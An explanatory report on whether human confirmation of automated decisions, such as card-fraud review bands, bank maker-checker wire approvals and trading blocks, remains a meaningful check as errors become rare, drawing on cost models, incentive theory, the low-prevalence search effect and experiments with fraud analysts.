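# Whether human confirmation of automated decisions remains a meaningful check

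## How human confirmation is built into automated decisions

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or propose decisions that people used to make. For example, a bank's model scores loan applications, an online shop's model scores card payments for fraud, and an employment office's program sorts job seekers into groups that get more or less help. Organisations that automate decisions often add a confirmation step, in which a person must approve, reject or pass on a decision before it takes effect.

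The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight meaningful when that involvement improves the decisions rather than being a formality. Courts and regulators apply a related legal test, meaningful human involvement, which depends on whether a person really took part in the decision.

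The phrase "human confirmation" is used for two different situations. In the first, a machine produces a decision or a score and a person confirms it, looking for the machine's errors. For example, a fraud analyst reviews a suspicious order with the model's score on the screen. In the second, a person enters an instruction, such as a wire transfer or a share order, and software holds it until that person or a colleague confirms it. This check is for human error or wrongdoing, such as a mistyped amount or an attempted theft, and the software may not estimate whether the instruction is right.

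### Score thresholds and the review band

A common design for detecting card fraud uses two score thresholds and sends transactions that fall between them to human reviewers. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes this design at a large, unnamed online merchant. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, gives each transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approves transactions that score under 500, which make up 82.1% of the total, and automatically declines those above 617, another 3.2%. Transactions that score from 500 to 617, the review band, are too uncertain to decide automatically. They go into a manual review queue, where an analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device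 and location, and the history of the card or account.

Out of every 10,000 transactions, 8,210 go straight through, 320 fail, and about 1,470 fall in the band for review. Reviewing these takes about 21 hours if analysts see the model's score (an average of 51 seconds per case) and about 32 hours if they see only the transaction data (79 seconds). The merchant's separate rules also send some transactions from outside the band to review, equal to 6.2% of all transactions in the data. If these are added to the band, analysts have about 2,090 cases to review, which takes about 30 hours at 51 seconds each.

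Where to put the thresholds depends on what mistakes cost. Amarasinghe and colleagues roughly estimated these costs from sales data and conversations with the analysts. Letting a fraud through costs about three times the value of the transaction, because the merchant loses the item, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud. Declining a genuine customer costs about 0.8 times the value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. If p is the probability of fraud, declining is cheaper when 3p > 0.8(1 − p), which means when p is above about 21%.

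A merchant with no analysts would put a single cut-off at that point. Automatic decisions are most costly there, because even the better of the two choices has an expected cost of about 63% of the transaction's value. So it makes sense to give analysts the cases on either side of the cut-off, as long as reviewing them saves more than the analysts' time costs. The base rate of fraud in the merchant's band is about 15%, or some 220 of the 1,470 cases.

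Moving a threshold changes the workload quickly. If scores were spread evenly across the band, raising the approval threshold from 500 to 520 would remove about 250 cases from the merchant's queue and reduce the work by 3.6 hours. The actual reduction is probably larger, since transactions are concentrated towards the low end of the scale. But those 250 purchases, including any fraudulent ones, would then go through without human review. Lowering the decline threshold also shortens the queue, but more genuine customers have their orders declined without human review. If the merchant lowers the approval threshold instead, the queue gains mostly genuine orders, so the base rate of fraud falls and analysts read more good orders for every bad one.

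The band doesn't account for how well people judge the cases in it. In this approach, which computer scientists call rejection learning, the model passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. A newer approach, learning to defer, also estimates how likely each person is to be right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out a practical problem with most versions of it. If one analyst is better than the model and every colleague, the best assignment in theory sends that analyst every case. Their method sets a maximum workload for each reviewer, then searches for the assignment with the lowest total cost of errors. In simulated fraud review with nine artificial analysts, it cut that cost by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The artificial analysts' mistakes follow a formula, though,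 so the result concerns how to divide the work and offers little evidence about how well tired people do it.

### Escalation

The merchant's analysts can approve a transaction, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst. The senior analyst then researches the buyer further or contacts the customer to ask whether they are trying to make the purchase. Contacting the customer is valuable because it can provide evidence the first analyst didn't have.

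Escalation is also slow. Amarasinghe and colleagues allow ten minutes for each escalated case, which explains most of the gap between the average of 79 seconds per case without the score and 51 with it. Without the score, analysts escalated 5.9% of cases, which over 1,470 cases comes to 87 escalations and 14.5 hours. With the score, they escalated 2.2%, or 32 cases and 5.4 hours. The first reading alone takes about 44 seconds per case without the score and 38 with it. The ten minutes is an estimate from conversations with the analysts, not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that every escalated case was decided correctly, because the analysts thought that very likely.

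### Confirming an instruction that a person entered

In a bank's wire room, where staff send large payments, the person confirming a payment usually checks a colleague's work. The check has to happen before the money is sent, because the payment may be impossible to reverse. A single transfer on Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large payments, can be one cent less than $1 billion. Fedwire settles each transfer immediately and irrevocably, according to *Wire Transfers* (2024), a set of procedures for examiners published by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer.

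Banks use a maker-checker rule, under which one person enters a transaction and at least one other must approve it. In the sequence described by the US examiners' handbook *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, an employee enters the payment at one terminal and the system passes it to a second, where an independent employee verifies that the details are accurate and the payment is properly authorised. The bank should send the payment to the Federal Reserve only after this check. Banks also offer the same control to their business customers. Citibank's *Why Dual Approval Matters* recommends it for all online payments, and the bank lets clients set up as many as nine levels of approval for large or sensitive ones.

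Supervisors focus much of their attention on keeping the roles separate. The FDIC asks examiners to consider whether different people set up access rights, originate payments and approve them, and whether each has a dollar limit. Examiners also check that nobody authorised to send wires holds two sets of credentials, which would let one person act as both maker and checker. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), from the NCUA, the US regulator of credit unions, also suggests a separate reconciler. If a small credit union doesn't have enough staff to separate these roles, the guidance allows a member of the board or supervisory committee to approve the wires instead.

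Separation of roles is a strong defence against theft, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a stolen login. It is weaker against honest mistakes, because it only guarantees that a second person has a chance to notice them. Citibank was following a rule of this kind when it mistakenly paid the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020.

Sometimes the only person who confirms an instruction is the one who typed it. Trading systems handle this with blocks, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading firm defines two kinds. A hard block stops a trade that hits a limit and cannot be overridden by the trader, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can override. A pop-up window on Citigroup's system listed hard and soft block alerts together, showing 18 lines at a time, and traders could override the soft blocks without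 reading the rest.

A soft block relies on the person who made the mistake to notice it moments later. A hard block works without anyone's attention, but someone has to choose the limit. A higher limit lets more mistakes through, while a lower one stops more large orders that the client wanted.

### Sampling and appeals

Some human review happens after a decision has taken effect. This review does not count as a confirmation step, but it supplies information that confirmation steps need.

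Mortgage lending has a well-developed system for reviewing loans after they close. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the rulebook of a company that buys home loans from US lenders, requires lenders to select closed loans for quality review at least once a month and to finish each cycle of selection, review, rebuttal and reporting within 90 days. Lenders must take a random sample and also make discretionary selections. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) explains that the random sample represents the quality of all the loans the lender originated in the period. Discretionary selections target loans where the lender expects problems, so they may well turn up more defects per file, but the lender can't project that rate onto its other loans.

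Sampling can estimate the error rate among decisions that nobody reviewed, but it comes too late to stop a bad loan from closing. At the online merchant, checking a random sample of the 82.1% of transactions that pass automatically would show how much fraud receives a score below 500. The review band cannot show this because it excludes those transactions.

Review on appeal starts when the person affected challenges a decision. The EDPS holds that organisations must explain an automated decision well enough for that person to understand and challenge it. Appeals bring in facts that the organisation lacked, but they are a skewed sample of its errors. Loan applicants may appeal a wrongful refusal, for example, but have no reason to appeal a loan granted by mistake. In card payments, cardholders dispute fraudulent charges that the system missed, but a customer who is wrongly declined may just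 use another card or shop elsewhere. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right.

### What the records show, and what to measure

A confirmation step records the reviewer's name, the time, and either "approved" or "rejected". An analyst who reads an order carefully and agrees with the automated decision leaves the same entry as one who presses "approve" without reading. Timestamps help only a little to distinguish the two. A two-second approval looks careless, but an experienced analyst can settle an easy case that fast, and a three-minute gap may be a careful reading or a phone call.

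Auditors have faced this problem with company accounts. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, told them that checking for a manager's sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" of whether the review works. Auditors must also test a control directly rather than infer that it is effective from error-free accounts, since there may have been no errors to find that year.

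Testing a confirmation step directly means finding out which decisions were wrong and what the reviewer did with them. Three rates describe how reviewers handle the decisions they receive. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that they correct. The false override rate is the share of correct decisions that they change. The override rate is the share of all decisions that they change, rightly or wrongly. An organisation can calculate the override rate from its logs. The other two require knowing the right answers, which can come from later events such as a disputed charge, from an independent second review, or from seeded cases. Seeded cases contain known errors and are placed in the queue to test whether reviewers find them.

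The override rate is easy to get, but it doesn't prove that people are checking. In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 2,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer reads the cases and changes 100 decisions, including most of the wrong ones. Another changes 100 at random. Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%.

| | No review | Reviewer who reads | Reviewer who changes cases at random |
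|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 of 1,900 | 20 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% | 5% |
| False override rate | 0% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 100 | 40 | 190 |

The two reviewers have identical override rates, but one removes more than half the errors while the other nearly doubles them. Real data can mislead in the same way. At the online merchant, analysts who could see the score declined 17.0% of transactions and those who could not declined 22.4%, but both groups caught almost exactly the same share of the fraud.

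A low override rate is no easier to interpret, because it may mean that the machine is nearly always right or that reviewers have stopped looking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Reviewers may see the contrary evidence and discount it, or they may never look for it because an answer is already on the screen. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that banks have begun to worry that their own staff may stop noticing the mistakes of models that are right most of the time.

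Under this definition, a reviewer who accepts a wrong output shows no bias if the screen holds nothing that could reveal the error. This matters when deciding what to fix, because the check cannot work in that case however hard the reviewer tries. Management can also keep the check from working. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A low number of overrides in such an office would reflect how it was managed and would be very weak evidence about the algorithm.

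A confirmation step should lead to better decisions than the machine's output alone. It reduces the number of errors only if bc is larger than (1 − b)f, where b is the share of decisions that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, c is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. In the made-up example, b is 5%, so the reviewer reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false override rate.

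Errors rarely cost the same, so each side of the comparison must be weighted by the cost of its errors. In the merchant's band, suppose 15% of transactions are fraudulent and all have equal value. At the costs given above, approving the whole band costs an average of 0.45 times the value of a transaction, and declining it all costs 0.68 times. Without analysts, the merchant would therefore do better to approve the whole band than to decline it, and better still to split it at a single score. Analysts reduce losses relative to blanket approval if their catch rate is more than about 1.5 times their false override rate. They must also save enough to pay for their 21 hours and outperform the single cut-off, which costs almost nothing to run.

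When a person entered the payment instruction, there is no machine decision to fall back on, so the alternative to checking it is to let it through unconfirmed. The value of the check then depends on how many errors the checker stops and how many good payments the checker holds up.

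## Theory: why checking weakens as errors become rare

When a machine improves, the people who confirm its decisions have fewer errors to find, and they will probably find a smaller share of them. Once errors are rare enough, thorough checking is no longer worth the time, and motivating people to do it becomes more expensive. People also tend to miss rare things when they look for them. Reviewers keep making mistakes of their own, which matter more when the machine makes fewer. Much of this also applies to someone who checks payments that a colleague has entered, since nearly all of those are correct.

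### The cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that takes time. A worker receives a draft from an AI system that contains an error with probability q. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). This formula comes from the search theory B. O. Koopman wrote up for the US Navy in 1946. It describes steady looking with no clue about where the error is, so each further minute adds less to the chance of finding it than the one before. If κ is 5, a worker finds 63% of errors by checking for five minutes and 86% by checking for ten.

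An error that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair. An error that gets through costs c minutes of someone's time later, where c is larger than R. Extending a check of V minutes by one more minute finds an error with a probability of about (q/κ)e^(−V/κ), and each error found saves c − R minutes. The extra minute pays as long as these two numbers multiplied together come to more than one minute. At V = 0, this condition becomes:

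q > κ/(c − R)

If the error rate q is below this threshold t, it is best not to check. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/t), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to correct. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to several error rates.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 10,000 drafts |
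|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

The catch rate falls from 92% to 15% as the machine improves, even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased. Until the error rate drops below the threshold, the number of errors that get through stays at 85, so a better machine saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers are neglecting their job, since an organisation that weighed all the consequences might choose the same amount of checking.

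The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a payment checker's time costs $1 a minute, κ is again 5 minutes, and a misdirected wire would cost the bank $1 million. Checking is then worth the cost if more than about one payment in 200,000 is wrong. Saving time is therefore a poor reason to stop checking large transfers, though it may be a good one for small card purchases.

Someone also has to establish that the error rate is below the threshold. If the true rate were at the threshold of 0.85%, the chance of auditing k drafts and finding no errors would be (1 − 0.0085)^k. This falls to 5% at about k = 352, so Lijo's worker needs 352 audited, error-free drafts of the same kind to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. The required number is roughly three divided by the threshold, or about 600,000 payments in the wire example. Unless it keeps auditing a random sample,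 an organisation that stops checking also stops collecting this evidence, so it may not notice if the machine gets worse.

Reviewers act on what they believe the error rate to be. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes it is x times lower than it really is, but still checks a little, loses a net κ(x − 1 − ln x) minutes per draft. Underestimating the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of checking but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because more errors get through. Overestimating it tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

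Improving a machine can make results worse if reviewers overrate it. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but reviewers wrongly conclude it is below 0.85% and stop checking. The errors that get through rise from 85 to 500 per 10,000 drafts. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar reversal in a model where workers divide limited effort among projects. Workers who overrate the AI put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined results worse. If workers underrate the AI, improving it still helps, but more slowly.

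Lijo tested part of the theory by having Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, check short financial briefs against company filings. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. In the prompt, looking up a line took 3 minutes and missing an error lost 10 hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either every line or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

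In another part of the test, 30% of the briefs were wrong but the rate given in the prompt was 3%. The model looked up about seven fewer lines per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so wrong figures went out only when it had not looked up such a line. The test covers one model that was following prices written into its prompt. It is not direct evidence about people, who seldom have such prices in front of them and who get tired.

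In theory, abrupt switches may occur among people too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. A tiny difference in how well two workers can spot errors may lead one to verify the output and the other to accept it unchecked, even though neither is biased. If so, a team's average checking time could be misleading. An average of four minutes might mean that half the team checks for eight minutes and the other half doesn't check at all.

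Lijo's exact results depend on strong assumptions: a draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and reviewers never "correct" something that was right. The logarithmic rule also fails under other plausible formulas for how quickly people find errors. But under all of them, believing that errors are rarer never gives a worker a reason to check for longer.

The worker in this model also weighs all the time lost to a missed error, even when other people lose it. A bank's reviewer may bear only a small part of that loss. If a missed error loses 600 minutes but only 60 of them matter to the reviewer, the error rate at which checking is worthwhile for the reviewer rises from 0.85% to 10%. Between those two rates, checking is worthwhile for the bank but not for the reviewer.

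### Paying people to check

An employer can try to close this gap by rewarding accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this gets more expensive as the machine improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The employer can't see how hard a reviewer works, so it pays according to whether the final decision is right. But if the machine is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything still earns nearly the full reward.

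Suppose checking a case properly costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct decision. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct decision from 90% to 98%, so the bonus must be at least $1/0.08, or $12.50, to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, checking raises the chance from 99% to 99.8%, and the bonus must be at least $125. At 0.1%, it must be at least $1,250. The employer also has to pay the bonus in almost every case, because almost every decision is correct.

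Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is a linear function of correct decisions and reviewers don't mind risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/q. They then allow any payment rule that rewards correct decisions and depends only on which ones were correct, including bonuses for overall accuracy and random spot checks. Required pay still grows without limit as q approaches zero, but for reviewers who don't mind risk, the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. They get around the problem by paying reviewers to catch errors in seeded cases, which the employer can supply however rarely the machine fails.

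This result concerns error rates that approach zero while the number of cases stays fixed. At realistic error rates, pooling many cases makes the problem much milder. Suppose the employer instead pays one bonus for every batch of 100 cases without an error. At an error rate of 1%, approving everything produces a clean batch 37% of the time, while checking everything raises this to 82%. Checking costs the reviewer $100 per batch, so a bonus of about $221 is enough. This is $2.21 per case, compared with $125 when the employer pays for each case separately. But the batches have to grow as the machine improves, and the employer has to find out whether every decision in them was right. A careful reviewer also loses the bonus almost one time in five through bad luck.

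According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational company might delay adopting advanced AI, use it without reviewers and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, 2020) found in an earlier theoretical model that an employer who wants a person to make an effort may invest less in the AI's reliability. Colliard and Zhao (*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, 2025) apply similar reasoning to investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer must pay a larger premium to get the worker to do the job properly.

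A company can also use a review band, which sends people only the cases where the machine is unsure. People then catch more errors per minute of checking because errors are more common in these cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. The best policy in the study automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones.

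In the contracting models, employers can't see how much effort reviewers make, and reviewers make an effort only for money. Neither assumption fully holds in a bank, where supervisors can see whether an analyst opened the supporting documents and many people care about doing their job well. But a fixed salary gives a reviewer even less financial reason to check than an accuracy bonus does.

### Why people miss rare targets

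Even people who are trying to find something may miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers looked for a target in a series of displays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Observers missed fewer targets in total when targets were rare, 0.3 per 100 displays compared with 3.5, but each target was more than four times as likely to be missed.

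Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have replicated it many times, including in searches for letters on a screen, hazards on the road, weapons in images of luggage and signs of cancer in mammograms. Training doesn't remove it. Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. The effect also seems to be gradual. In an experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people searched for several kinds of target, and the more common a kind was, the less often they missed it.

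The size of the effect varies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners at work. Other problems probably contribute to the baggage screeners' rate, because rarity alone produced far lower miss rates in Wolfe's experiment.

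Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people get used to finding nothing and give up sooner. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and found that neither slowing people's responses nor having two people search together raised detection, which suggests that haste is not the whole cause. The only remedy that raised detection was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also rejects early quitting as the explanation, at least for moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention. They tested 60 members of the public on targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

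People may also become more reluctant to report a target when they expect few of them. Psychologists call this a criterion shift, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines it in a meta-analysis. In signal detection theory, each display gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target, and the observer reports one if the evidence passes a certain level, the criterion. To make as few mistakes as possible, the observer should report a target only if the evidence is at least (1 − π)/π times as likely with a target as without one, where π is the share of displays that contain a target. This ratio is 1 when π is 50% and 99 when π is 1%.

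When half the displays contain a target, an observer might miss 7% of targets and wrongly report one in 7% of empty displays. In the standard version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the same observer should miss about 53% of targets when only 1% of displays contain one, and false alarms should fall to about 0.1% of empty displays. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured a miss rate of 30%, well below 53%, so missing many rare targets doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Those misses are still dangerous if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with a weapon or a large fraudulent payment.

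All of this evidence applies only indirectly to banks and merchants. Reviewing a payment mostly involves reading and comparing records rather than searching pictures, so the effect could be larger or smaller. If it carries over, it should be weaker in the online merchant's review band, where about 15% of cases are fraudulent, than in a wire room, where a checker may go months without seeing an error.

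### When review adds errors

Reviewers also change decisions that were right, and a more accurate machine gives them more right decisions to change. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1% are wrong, and a reviewer catches 50% of the wrong decisions but wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 50 of the 100 errors but introduces 198 new ones among the 9,900 correct decisions, so the total rises from 100 to 248.

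The same reviewer would be useful with a less accurate machine. If 15% of 10,000 decisions were wrong, the reviewer would correct 750 and wrongly override 170. The reviewer breaks even when about 3.8% of decisions are wrong, because half of the wrong decisions then equals 2% of the correct ones. When only 1% are wrong, a reviewer who catches half the errors needs a false override rate below about 0.5% to correct more decisions than they spoil.

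Review can still be worthwhile if the errors it corrects cost more than the ones it adds. In this example, they would have to cost about four times as much. For the online merchant, a missed fraud costs 3 times the transaction's value and a declined customer costs 0.8 times, a ratio of 3.75. If all 100 errors were frauds that the machine had approved, and all transactions had the same value, the reviewer's corrections would save 150 times that value and the errors the reviewer added would cost 158 times that value. The merchant would be slightly worse off even before paying the reviewer.

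This calculation holds the reviewer's two rates fixed, whereas a criterion shift would lower both as errors become rare. If the observer from the signal detection example reviewed these 10,000 decisions using the criterion that suits a base rate of 50%, they would catch 93 of the 100 errors but wrongly change 693 correct decisions. After shifting the criterion, they would catch 47 errors and wrongly change 12 correct decisions. The caution that makes people miss rare errors also protects correct decisions. Pressing reviewers to find more errors can therefore backfire if they respond by changing more decisions of every kind.

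The argument is weaker when a person checks a payment that a colleague entered. A false alarm then usually means a delay and a phone call, and even 198 phone calls may cost little compared with one misdirected wire of $1 million.

### Adding more checkers

Banks often have several people approve a large payment, since any one of them might miss an error. If each of n checkers misses an error with probability m, and their misses are independent, all n miss it with probability mⁿ. If m is 10%, this is 1% for two checkers and 0.1% for three.

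Misses are not independent if the checkers share a mistaken belief. For example, they may all misunderstand the same setting in the payment software, as Citibank's staff did when they paid Revlon's lenders. Let s be the probability that the checkers share a belief that hides a given error. If they do, they all miss it. If they don't, which has probability 1 − s, they check independently and all miss it with probability mⁿ. The total probability that everyone misses the error is:

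s + (1 − s)mⁿ

The table shows the results when m is 10% and s is either zero or 5%.

| Checkers | Chance that all miss the error, no shared belief | Chance that all miss the error, s = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

If there is a 5% chance that the checkers share a belief that makes them miss an error, the third checker lowers the risk of missing it by less than one percentage point, and no number of checkers can bring that risk below 5%. If two people have missed an error, there is an 84% chance (5/5.95) that a shared belief is the reason, and a third person with the same belief will miss it too.

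The formula assumes that adding reviewers doesn't change how hard each one works, which is probably optimistic. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time leaves an error in 0.85% of drafts, the rate at which further checking stops being worthwhile. A second reviewer with the same skills and information, who trusts the first, should therefore spend no time checking. And if the first reviewer relies on the second to catch mistakes, both may check very little.

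Making the checkers less alike can help more than adding another checker. With two checkers, halving s to 2.5% lowers the chance that both miss an error from 5.95% to about 3.5%. A bank might make its checkers less alike by having the second person compare the payment with the customer's original request, without relying on the first person's notes or explanation.

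## Experiments with people who review fraud alerts

Two experiments measured real catch rates, in place of the invented ones in the theoretical examples above. In both, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed past orders from the online merchant's review band, and the researchers already knew which orders were fraudulent. The analysts worked first from the transaction data alone, then with the model's fraud score added, and finally with an explanation of the score as well. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether seeing the score made the analysts more accurate.

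### Two experiments with opposite results

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) selected orders so that about half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline them. With the data alone, the analysts decided 62% of 200 cases correctly and took 59.5 seconds on average. With the score added, they took 44.6 seconds but decided only 51% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

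The evidence for this drop is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the score made no difference. The researchers set their threshold for significance at 10%, while many fields use 5%. The two sets of orders also contained different proportions of fraud. The published percentages fit whole numbers of cases only if 92 of the 200 orders reviewed without the score were fraudulent, compared with 104 of the 196 reviewed with it. The analysts accepted about three quarters of all orders, so they did better on the set with more genuine ones. Giving fraudulent and genuine orders equal weight shrinks the gap from 11 percentage points to about 7.

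Amarasinghe and colleagues then ran a larger version, with 500 orders for each kind of screen. They kept the band's real fraud rate of about 15% and let the analysts escalate cases. This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03).

The table treats approval as the default decision, so the catch rate covers frauds stopped and the false override rate covers genuine orders declined.

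| | Jesus and colleagues, data only | Same experiment, with score | Amarasinghe and colleagues, data only | Same experiment, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Catch rate | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| False override rate | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Average time per case | 59.5 s | 44.6 s | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |
| Cases escalated | not possible | not possible | 5.9% | 2.2% |

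Accuracy treats a missed fraud and a declined customer as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the merchant's possible revenue the analysts' mistakes would lose:

(3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of genuine orders declined) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

The 3 and the 0.8 are the merchant's estimated costs for the two kinds of mistake. The 4 is the weight on each genuine order, made up of one for the sale and three for what the customer is likely to buy later. This loss fell from 9.5% to 8.9% with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

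The gain in accuracy saved little money because the analysts caught almost the same share of frauds with and without the score. The gain came from declining fewer genuine customers, about 28 fewer per 500 orders. Each avoided decline saves 0.8 times the value of an order, so together they save about as much as catching seven or eight more frauds.

A loss of 8.9% equals about 36% of the value of the genuine orders in the sample. The percentage looks small partly because the formula divides by future purchases as well as current ones. The cost estimates are rough, so the researchers tried other values, including costs for a missed fraud from one to six times the value of the order. No combination produced a significant difference between any of the screens, but with only about 75 frauds per screen, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

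### Why the results differ

The different fraud rates change the accuracy figures but don't explain why they moved in opposite directions. If the analysts in the 2021 experiment had kept the same catch and false override rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% without the score and 72% with it. The first figure is close to the 76.6% that Amarasinghe and colleagues measured. At the same fraud rate, then, analysts in the two experiments were about equally accurate from the data alone, but their results differed when they saw the score. With it, they caught 25% of frauds in one experiment and 49% in the other, a gap too large to be due to chance alone.

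The score may have misled the analysts in the 2021 experiment. Raising the share of frauds from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds that a given order is fraudulent by about 5.7, so an order that the model correctly rated as 15% likely to be fraudulent in normal business would have been 50% likely to be fraudulent in this sample. Unless the researchers adjusted the scores for the new mix, an analyst who trusted them would have approved too many frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that analysts bring expectations from their daily work and do worse when half the orders are fraudulent.

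Practice may also have helped, since the analysts had already taken part in the first experiment. The later experiment is the better guide to live review because it used the real fraud rate and allowed escalation. The earlier one is still a useful warning that a score can harm decisions if the mix of cases changes and nobody updates the score.

### Explanations raised confidence without improving decisions

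In the final stage of both experiments, the screen listed the six features that most influenced the score. Features that lowered the suspicion of fraud were green, and those that raised it were red. The researchers generated these lists with LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features picked at random. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

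| On the screen | Revenue lost | Average time per case | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 48.6% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51 s | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 s | 29.9% |

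None of the real explanations reduced losses compared with the score alone, and losses were about the same with the fake explanations as with the real ones. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The low catch rate with irrelevant facts might mean that the facts distracted the analysts, but the analysts saw them near the end of the experiment, when they were approving more orders anyway.

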